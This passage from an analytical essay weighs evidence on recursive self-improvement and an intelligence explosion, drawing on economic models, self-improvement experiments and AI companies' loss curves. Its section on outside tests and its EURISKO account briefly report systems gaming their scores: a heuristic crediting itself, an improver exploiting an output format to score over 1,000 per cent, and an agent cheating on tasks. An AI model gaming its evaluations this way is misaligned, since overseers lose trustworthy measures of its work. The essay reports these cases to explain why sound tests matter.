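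An "explosion" in this model can also be very gradual. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent, after allowing for duplicated work. A thousandfold increase would raise it by about 60 per cent. Simulations that barely pass the test therefore produce results much closer to those that barely fail than to a sudden leap in intelligence.

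The high estimate of capability returns rests on little evidence. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the pattern to all tasks over one hour, the estimate would be about 1.4. Setting σ to zero would have almost the same effect, and both changes together would lower the estimate to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also clearly scoped and automatically scored. AI research may still need people because some of its tasks are vague, such as deciding what to work on, and not simply because some are long.

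A more serious omission is the compute needed to train new systems and run experiments. The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent an explosion. It tests whether AI labor could grow fast enough, assuming there are always enough chips for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result is right, the probability of an explosion is much lower than 49 per cent.

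The model also omits factors that could make an intelligence explosion more likely. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, and the model never reaches full automation. In its equations, full automation would remove the capability condition, leaving only the efficiency condition, which holds in 56 per cent of simulations.

### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

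Estimates of the most important input differ by more than a factor of ten. The table shows yearly gains that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collected from other studies, and the value of r that each gain would imply if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, only gains that are the same at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
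| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models, judged by price | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All AI software, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All AI software, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The estimates differ partly because some cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Estimates for all AI software also include later training and better ways of using the finished model, so they should be higher.

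Researchers also rarely observe efficiency directly. They usually estimate how much a model should have improved from extra compute and attribute the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Any error about compute therefore distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress, and companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024.

Prices are also an imperfect measure of progress in AI research. The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but cheaper chips and changes in profit margins account for part of that. Companies can also spend more on training a small model so that it costs less to run, which shifts costs from running the model to training it. The 3.2-fold figure excludes the effect of better hardware, but it comes from a small number of models over a short period.

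The largest discrepancy comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular inventions. Extrapolating to the largest models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Inventions that help large models more than small ones, such as the transformer design behind today's chatbots, contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

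Suppose, for example, that a new design cuts the compute for a training run from C operations to C^0.9. That is a saving of a factor of 10 for a run of 10^10 operations, and a factor of 100 for a run of 10^20. A company that keeps moving to larger runs would therefore become more efficient every year, even if nobody invented anything else. That part of its progress would stop if it stopped buying chips.

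If most past gains were of this kind, estimates based on them overstate r for a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, and further research then achieves nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also offer the less discouraging explanation that companies may have invented methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. A company with a fixed supply would have reason to look for methods that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do. Another reason the 1.09-fold figure is probably too low is that it leaves out every invention that works best at large scale. A company whose compute stopped growing today would still have an enormous amount, so it would benefit from new inventions that work at that scale.

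### How strong is the loop now?

Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process is heading once AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

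In their calculation, the strength of the loop is r multiplied by how strongly research effort responds to better algorithms. They set r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling every year. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 ECI points. To keep the process going, those points would have to double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

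The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster, but Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would then raise research effort by about 48 per cent instead of 100, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56.

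The weakest input is the fourfold gain. The engineers reported it themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The value of r may also be too high, because research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the latest models have probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did, and an average over 16 points may hide that increase. In a note published by METR, two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

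In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same model but is more skeptical. He estimates the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, which means it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At that strength, with the other inputs unchanged, each ECI point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and doubling the efficiency of the algorithms would add 7 to 15 per cent.

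Moderate assumptions are enough to produce a gap of this size. The fourfold gain applies to people's work, but research also needs compute for experiments. If people's work accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only 59 per cent. The loop would then have to be about five times stronger. If the productivity gain is instead twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop would have to be about 11 times stronger. Naam's conclusion is therefore plausible for the present. It depends most on how much AI helps researchers and how much the need to run experiments slows them down.

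Those inputs could change as AI takes over more tasks, because each improvement in AI would then affect a larger part of the research. Eth and Davidson's reply about compute applies here too. If better algorithms also make experiments need less compute, the two-thirds of research effort that depends on compute rises along with the rest. With full automation and these more efficient experiments, doubling efficiency would double research effort, and the strength of the loop would equal r. Naam and Tadepalli could therefore both be right, because the loop could be far too weak today and close to the threshold later.

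*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's other arguments, which are that AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute, and that there is no sign yet of faster progress. However, METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but as with computer chips, rising costs alone don't show whether a growing AI workforce could keep up. Naam expects very fast progress in any case and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

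Another objection is that AI progress depends on data, which AI researchers can't simply think up. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel commissioned a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) reports that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Patel argues that this is ordinary machine-learning work, which AI could take over. His argument is convincing for that kind of data, though the comparison used public data sets, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that companies can make the gain from filtering only once. It applies less to skills that lack good text to filter.

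A weak software loop wouldn't rule out a slower intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone, one that also needs AI to design better chips, and one that needs AI to build chip factories as well. Each added loop increases the total feedback but takes longer to complete. AI companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. A software loop with a strength of 0.56 would need another 0.44 from these sources to reach the threshold of 1, while one with a strength of 0.1 would need another 0.9.

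### The estimates compared

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is 1 in every row of the table. The last two rows give the current strength of the whole loop. The other rows measure returns that would decide the outcome once AI did most or all of the research.

| Estimate | Data | Result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Software progress in several fields, number of researchers | 1 to 4 | The number of people measures all research effort |
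| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | AI research resembles work on one game |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | Computer vision is typical of AI |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | Computer vision is typical of AI |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | Past gains did not depend on growing compute |
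| Tadepalli, efficiency | Four measures of efficiency, staff at AI companies | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Experiments never run short of compute |
| Tadepalli, capability | METR's time horizons and task lengths | 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22) | The length of a task determines whether AI can do it |
| Cunningham and colleagues | ECI scores, engineers' own reports | About 0.56 | Engineers really are four times as productive |
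| Naam | The model of Cunningham and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.2 | The loop will not become much stronger |

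## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

The estimates of r come from companies and fields in which people still do most of the research. Researchers have also tested the loop itself, on a much smaller scale, by tasking a program with improving its own code. These experiments can show directly whether a system builds something better than itself, and whether its gains then shrink. The results depend heavily on which parts of the system can change, since a loop may use up the improvements available in one part while the others could still improve a lot.

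### EURISKO

In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics with a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. It started from simple facts about sets and arrived at the concept of prime numbers, but its heuristics stayed the same throughout. Lenat and Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM got stuck because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it reached.

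EURISKO, its successor, treated heuristics as one more subject to explore, so one heuristic could write, modify or rate another. People still supplied the first heuristics, the subject matter and the tests. In the best-known test, EURISKO designed fleets for a science-fiction naval war game that gives each player a trillion credits to spend on ships, and simulated battles determined the score. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, EURISKO found the winning fleet after some 10,000 battles. Most opponents had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun and little armor, and EURISKO's strange fleet destroyed them. The organizers changed the rules, and Lenat won a second national tournament with a new design.

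Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for EURISKO's Traveller TCS win, because he had picked out some of the good ideas and removed faulty design rules that would have wasted enormous amounts of time. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that even 40 per cent is too much for EURISKO, because Lenat was promoting his software and may have used it mainly for tedious simulations. On either account, EURISKO depended on a person to keep it on track. One of its heuristics earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable.

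Lenat and Brown thought heuristics were much harder to discover than mathematics because of how the two were represented. AM stored mathematical ideas as short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that small changes to the programs often gave sensible new ideas. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always gave a useless one. EURISKO therefore used a new language in which small changes to heuristics made sense more often. This helped for a while, but then EURISKO stopped finding good new heuristics. Lenat concluded that such programs contained too little knowledge about the world to keep learning, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

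### Rewriting the code around a language model

Language models remove much of the difficulty that Lenat and Brown described, because their edits to a program usually make sense. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short "improver" program that prompts a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the highest-scoring one. They then ran the improver on its own code, ran the resulting improver on itself, and so on.

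The language model and the scoring never changed. An improver's score was the average accuracy of the programs it produced for a puzzle. The puzzle is to work out which digits in a string of ones and zeros determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. With GPT-4, the average score rose over one to three rounds. One of the better improvers also beat the original improver on five tasks it had not been developed for. The success rate on small 3-SAT problems rose from 21 to 75 per cent, but the gain on an assignment problem was only 1.5 percentage points.

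With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell instead, and only 12 per cent of the runs gained at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but wrote faulty code for them, so a damaged improver carried out the next round. The same loop could therefore take off with one model and fail with another, as the chain-reaction model predicts. Even with GPT-4, the improver didn't get better in every round, because getting better at puzzles doesn't necessarily make it better at improving itself.

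In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its tools, its instructions and its way of working, but not the language model inside it. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming tasks instead. It keeps every version that can still edit code, and any of these can be modified to produce the next one.

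After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had found more precise ways to edit files and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

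In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents never took over the job, and the gains tapered off quickly. In another, each version had to build on the latest one, without an archive, and a bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the best agent's line of ancestors got worse twice, at rounds 4 and 56. An archive is thus a partial answer to the worry about local maxima, since the search can pass through worse versions to reach better ones.

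The run ended because the experiment was over, not because the agent had stopped improving. It took two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have improved the agent further. With a score of 50 per cent, the agent was about as good as the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

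AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves other programs rather than rewriting its own code. Some of those programs help to train the Gemini models it runs on, so it can indirectly improve itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, then build on the best correct programs.

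These experiments can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules before they guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one important matrix multiplication routine by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The routine therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used routine, up to 32.5 per cent faster. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling jobs recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

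A 1 per cent saving is worth a great deal of money to Google, but it adds very little feedback. If the efficiency of pretraining rises 2.7-fold a year, as in one of the estimates above, ordinary research brings a 1 per cent gain about every four days. The loop would also sustain itself only if each 1 per cent saving led to further savings at least as large, and a model that trains 1 per cent faster is hardly any better at finding them. AlphaEvolve does cut the time engineers need for this kind of work from weeks to days, which could matter more if it applies to many routines.

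### Better agents and better improvers

A system that gets better at its tasks may not get better at making improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a roadmap of research on self-improvement. They sort systems by what changes and where the feedback comes from, in seven milestones that run from revising a single answer to revising the mechanism that produces improvements. To test for the last milestone, researchers have to compare how much the old and new improvers each add to the same starting system with the same budget, which few have done.

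The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to choose what each agent should improve next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite this procedure too. Gains on Polyglot were about the same as before, but the change helped more in other fields. Improvers that had developed on robotics and paper review also produced good agents for grading mathematics, and nearly all of this benefit came from the improver rather than the agent it had built. The model and the tests stayed fixed, and the researchers say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

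Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested self-improvement on an agent that runs machine-learning experiments. An outer agent rewrote the research agent's code and kept a new version only if it did better on hidden tests. The language models and the outer agent did not change. In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, two of them in the first six steps and the last at step 85. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. It also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any used in the self-improvement process.

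Those benchmarks are good evidence that the improvements are real, but the number of rewrites kept is much weaker evidence that the improvements build on one another. If all 100 versions had scores drawn at random from the same distribution, the best score would still be beaten about four times after the first version. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues also used one of the improved agents to run the outer loop. According to Liu and colleagues, three runs with the new agent and three with the original ended at almost the same score, about 0.78. So the agent had become better at research tasks, but there was no sign that it had become better at improving research agents.

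MetaRSI-v1 (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *MetaRSI / RSI2*) gives a clearer result. It let a fairly small open model change its scaffold, write its own training data and retrain some of its weights. After each round, another part of the system could revise the instructions for choosing among these options. The same model played every role, and the only outside help was a test that marked answers right or wrong. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks. The last row instead covers six frontier models on a single coding benchmark, where the loop could change only the scaffolds because the models' weights were not available.

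| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Rounds 3 and 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, original improver | 10.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Small model, revised improver | 10.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 26.2 |
| Six frontier models, scaffold only | 7.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 (round 3 only) | not run | 11.3 |

Both improvers began the second round with the same system and the same budget, and the revised one improved the system by 47 per cent more than the original did. Liu and colleagues ask for this sort of comparison, although this one leaves out the resources spent revising the improver. It is also about as close as any experiment has come to testing Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and the result mostly counts against the thesis. Although the improver got much better, the second round still produced a smaller gain than the first, and the gains kept shrinking.

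Between the second round and the fifth, the gains fell by an average of 48 per cent a round with the original improver and 42 per cent with the revised one. Both rates are close to that in Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the last. If the gains kept shrinking at those rates, all later rounds together would add less than one point with the original improver and about two with the revised one.

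The benchmarks' upper limit of 100 explains only part of the shrinking gains. The small model's average rose from 40 to 66, so it still had plenty of room to improve overall. The limit matters more for the frontier models, which started at 80, but their gains also shrink when measured as the share of remaining failures removed. The first round removed 37 per cent of the failures, the second 22 per cent of those that remained, and the third 12 per cent.

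### Why the gains shrink

The easiest improvements tend to come first, as in any research. In loops where a model revises its own answers, a further problem is identifying which answers to change.

Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly and then reviews its answers. It spoils a fraction a of the correct ones and repairs a fraction b of the wrong ones. Its accuracy after the review is

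p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × b

Suppose each review spoils a share a of the model's correct answers and repairs a share b of its wrong ones. If a is 5 per cent and b is 20 per cent, a model that starts with 60 per cent of its answers correct gets to 65 after one review and 68.75 after two, and levels off at 80, which is b ÷ (a + b). A model that starts at 95 per cent gets worse, because it has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. A model can therefore improve on its own answers only if it is better at checking them than at producing them.

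*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews experiments that show both effects. Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, stops helping after a few rounds. Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its solutions to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89 per cent after two. When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to tell it when to stop, its accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. This outside information kept it from changing correct answers to wrong ones, which makes *a* zero in the formula.

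Training a model on its own output can do more lasting damage. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human text, then trained each new model on text written by the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Researchers call this model collapse. It happens partly because rare things disappear from the training text. A fact that appears in one of every thousand documents has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand, and a model trained on a sample without it cannot recover it.

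The harm from training models on generated text depends on how that text is combined with human text. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a very small share of generated text can stop a larger training set from helping. But in Shumailov's experiments, keeping a tenth of the original human text prevented most of the damage. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stay bounded if each generation of models adds its text to the original data instead of replacing that data.

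Filtering can even make a model's own output useful for training. In a 2022 method called STaR, a model wrote out its reasoning for thousands of common-sense questions, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 37 to 73 per cent. Most of the reasoning came from the model, but the researchers used an answer key to decide which of it to trust.

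Tan and colleagues put this more strongly. They call a loop without outside information a "closed amplifier", which can arrange what a model already knows but can't add to it. They count a test result as outside information, so their claim doesn't conflict with the success of AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the results of its games. But the claim can't fully explain the shrinking gains in their own experiment, because that loop received test results in every round.

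Outside tests need to be sound, because a self-improvement loop will exploit their flaws. One of STOP's improvers returned its predictions in an unexpected format and scored over 1,000 per cent for accuracy. In the experiment by Srikanth and colleagues, the research agent never saw the scores used to decide whether to keep it. Its rate of cheating fell from 55 to 32 per cent on a type of task not used in the loop. Hidden tests therefore seem to help, although the remaining rate is still high.

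The need for tests explains where self-improvement has worked so far. Of the 45 systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69 per cent rely on a test that a computer can mark, such as whether a program runs correctly. They found no closed loops in eight of the 22 fields they looked at.

### Research that no program can mark

In much AI research, results can be scored. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases in which agents ran machine-learning experiments largely by themselves. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and keeps the changes that lower the loss. Agents from the company Prime Intellect beat the human baseline in a contest to train a model about the size of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Other agents have found better ways for a weak model to supervise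 the training of a stronger one.

Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents do research without a score to work toward. Their project, CRUX, tests AI on long, realistic tasks. Its first test, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), was to get an app into Apple's App Store. For the research test, they gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers, one question per agent, and had researchers who had written the papers grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for experiments.

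The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

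The agents had another AI review their drafts. It found many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The reviewer seems to have been able to spot bad work, but the agents couldn't use its criticism to produce better research. Checking research may therefore have been easier than producing it, which a self-improvement loop requires. But the reviewer never saw a good paper, so Kirgis and colleagues warn that it may simply reject everything.

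This test covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Repeating one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, but stronger models have come out since. It is also unclear how much the result matters for an intelligence explosion. Agents that are good at engineering could do most of the work if most progress in AI comes from improving measurable things, but they would leave the most important part to people if it depends on choosing the right questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the balance between these two sources of progress at the leading companies.

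### Has any system kept improving?

El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that no AI architecture had shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He added that every experiment designed to test the idea had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then quickly plateaued.

His second claim was already wrong when he made it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, published six months earlier, had more than doubled its score over 80 rounds. In 2026, Srikanth and colleagues' system was still finding improvements at step 85, and MetaRSI-v1 improved in all five rounds, though very little in the last.

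The first claim holds up better, because a system has to meet all three conditions at once. Srikanth and colleagues' system ran by itself for eight days, which is reasonably autonomous and at least somewhat sustained, but it worked towards a fixed score on tasks that people had chosen. CRUX's agents had an open-ended task and did badly. None of these experiments meets all three conditions, and none shows gains that grow from one round to the next.

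El Louadi also argues that rising costs show diminishing returns. Between 2020 and 2025, annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the best models were close to the maximum score by 2025, so the gains had to shrink however fast AI was improving.

### When the model changes too

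Most of these loops could change only the scaffold, the code that gives a model its tools and instructions. Such a loop has to level off eventually, because even the best scaffold can't make a model do more than it is capable of, but a better model may raise the plateau. Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any further search, the agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from its earlier best of 50 per cent. The newer model solved only 19 per cent in the original agent, so the improvements to the scaffold still helped after the model changed.

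MetaRSI-v1's gains shrank even though it could change the model's weights, so retraining may not be enough to prevent diminishing returns. When Tan and colleagues gave the whole first-round budget to retraining, the gain was 3.9 points, compared with 6.6 for changes to the scaffold alone. But this retraining was very limited. It adjusted a small set of added weights, started from the same base model each time, and used data the model had written itself. An AI company can give its next model a new design, more computing power and better data, and can build new tests for it to practice on.

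Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suspect there is a more basic barrier. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. They propose that a language model would need something like a complete, usable description of itself to get above that level, and current models don't seem to have one. This may be true of a system that has to redesign every part of itself alone, but designers can improve a model they don't fully understand by changing its training and measuring the result. The same reply applies to Aleksander's objection about self-knowledge.

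A plateau with a fixed model is therefore weak evidence about loops that train new models. It shows that one source of improvement runs out, which almost everyone expects, but not how quickly new models would provide others. The experiments are evidence against a failure of takeoff in the strict sense, since several systems have built better versions of themselves. They are evidence for diminishing returns only while the base model stays the same. To test the full loop, researchers would have to let AI design and train a new base model in each of several rounds, on a fixed stock of chips, and measure whether the gains shrink. Only organizations that can afford to train many large models could run that experiment at the scale that matters.

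## Measurements from AI companies since 2022

The leading AI companies are already running an uncontrolled test of the full loop, because they train new base models every few months and AI does a growing share of the work. But their chips, staff and budgets have also grown, so faster progress could have several causes. Their data can still show whether frontier progress is slowing, and give some indication of how much AI itself has changed the pace.

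### Scaling laws

Companies track how well a model has learned to predict text with the pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as "log-perplexity". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over many such predictions. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 40 per cent would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69. (Models really predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

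Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs to predict how the loss falls as compute grows. A common form is

Loss = floor + constant ÷ compute^α

The floor is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Jared Kaplan and his colleagues estimated the exponent α (alpha) at about 0.05 in 2020. At that value, each 10% cut in the remaining avoidable loss requires about eight times as much compute.

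Scaling laws therefore describe diminishing returns. If chips and better methods together raised effective compute by the same factor every year, loss would fall slightly less each year than it did the year before.

### OpenAI's sudden drop

In November 2026 OpenAI published its own loss values in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He proposed the loss as a shared measure of progress that companies could use in setting common safety standards. The table gives his values, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the typical probability that each implies for the correct token.

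| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37 per cent | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40 per cent | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47 per cent | The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 per cent | Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

A rise from 40 to 47 per cent looks small next to the change in what the models can do, and no accepted theory connects the two. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

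OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

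Taken at face value, this is the opposite of diminishing returns. But the loss fell less steadily during the slow period than a straight line suggests. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the slower rate. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The second drop began with GPT-5.3.

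Delayed progress would also produce a long plateau followed by a drop. Between 2023 and late 2025, nearly all of OpenAI's gains came from the stages after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Researchers may have kept finding better pretraining methods during those years, and OpenAI kept adding chips. If few of those methods and chips went into new base models, two years of improvements could have arrived all at once.

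*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how this could happen in a related case. If companies agreed not to push pre-training loss below a set level but kept doing research, they would build up methods they weren't using. A company that later broke the agreement could then improve very quickly until it was close to its original trend.

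If a backlog explains OpenAI's drop, the average since GPT-4 is the fairest measure of the underlying pace. The loss fell by an average of about 0.045 a year, assuming the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from mid-2026. That is twice the slower rate in METR's analysis but less than a third of the faster one. The drop should also level off soon, because a company can use up a backlog only once.

Some of the curve's shape may come from the way OpenAI measured it, a worry Toby Ord has raised, though Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the pattern. One possible problem is that OpenAI divided text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If tokens became 5 per cent longer, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress made in 2024, but it wouldn't produce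 a drop in 2026.

The choice of test text could matter more. The sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and consists of the company's own code. If AI models wrote some of that code, it might be easier for later models to predict than code written by people.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4. It is some evidence that OpenAI's drop wasn't peculiar to one small sample. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, describes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on capability.

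One model can't establish a trend, and the two companies' losses aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the test text and the tokens. A sharp drop in loss at both companies within a year could mean that AI was helping both, or that both had returned to pretraining after concentrating on reinforcement learning.

Compute alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's recent progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. His statement doesn't cover unreleased models, so the November model may have used much more.

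McCandlish's figure also affects the estimate of how far software could still improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assumed 10^29 operations for GPT-6. If a comparable model needs only 10^26, the remaining room for improvement shrinks from about 13 orders of magnitude to 10. That is still enormous, but companies may already have made some of those improvements.

### Why test scores show a smaller change

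Progress on tests of finished models has sped up too, but by far less than a factor of seven. The main reason for the difference is probably that the loss leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

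*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of this 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning. A thirtyfold increase in training efficiency would produce roughly the same gain.

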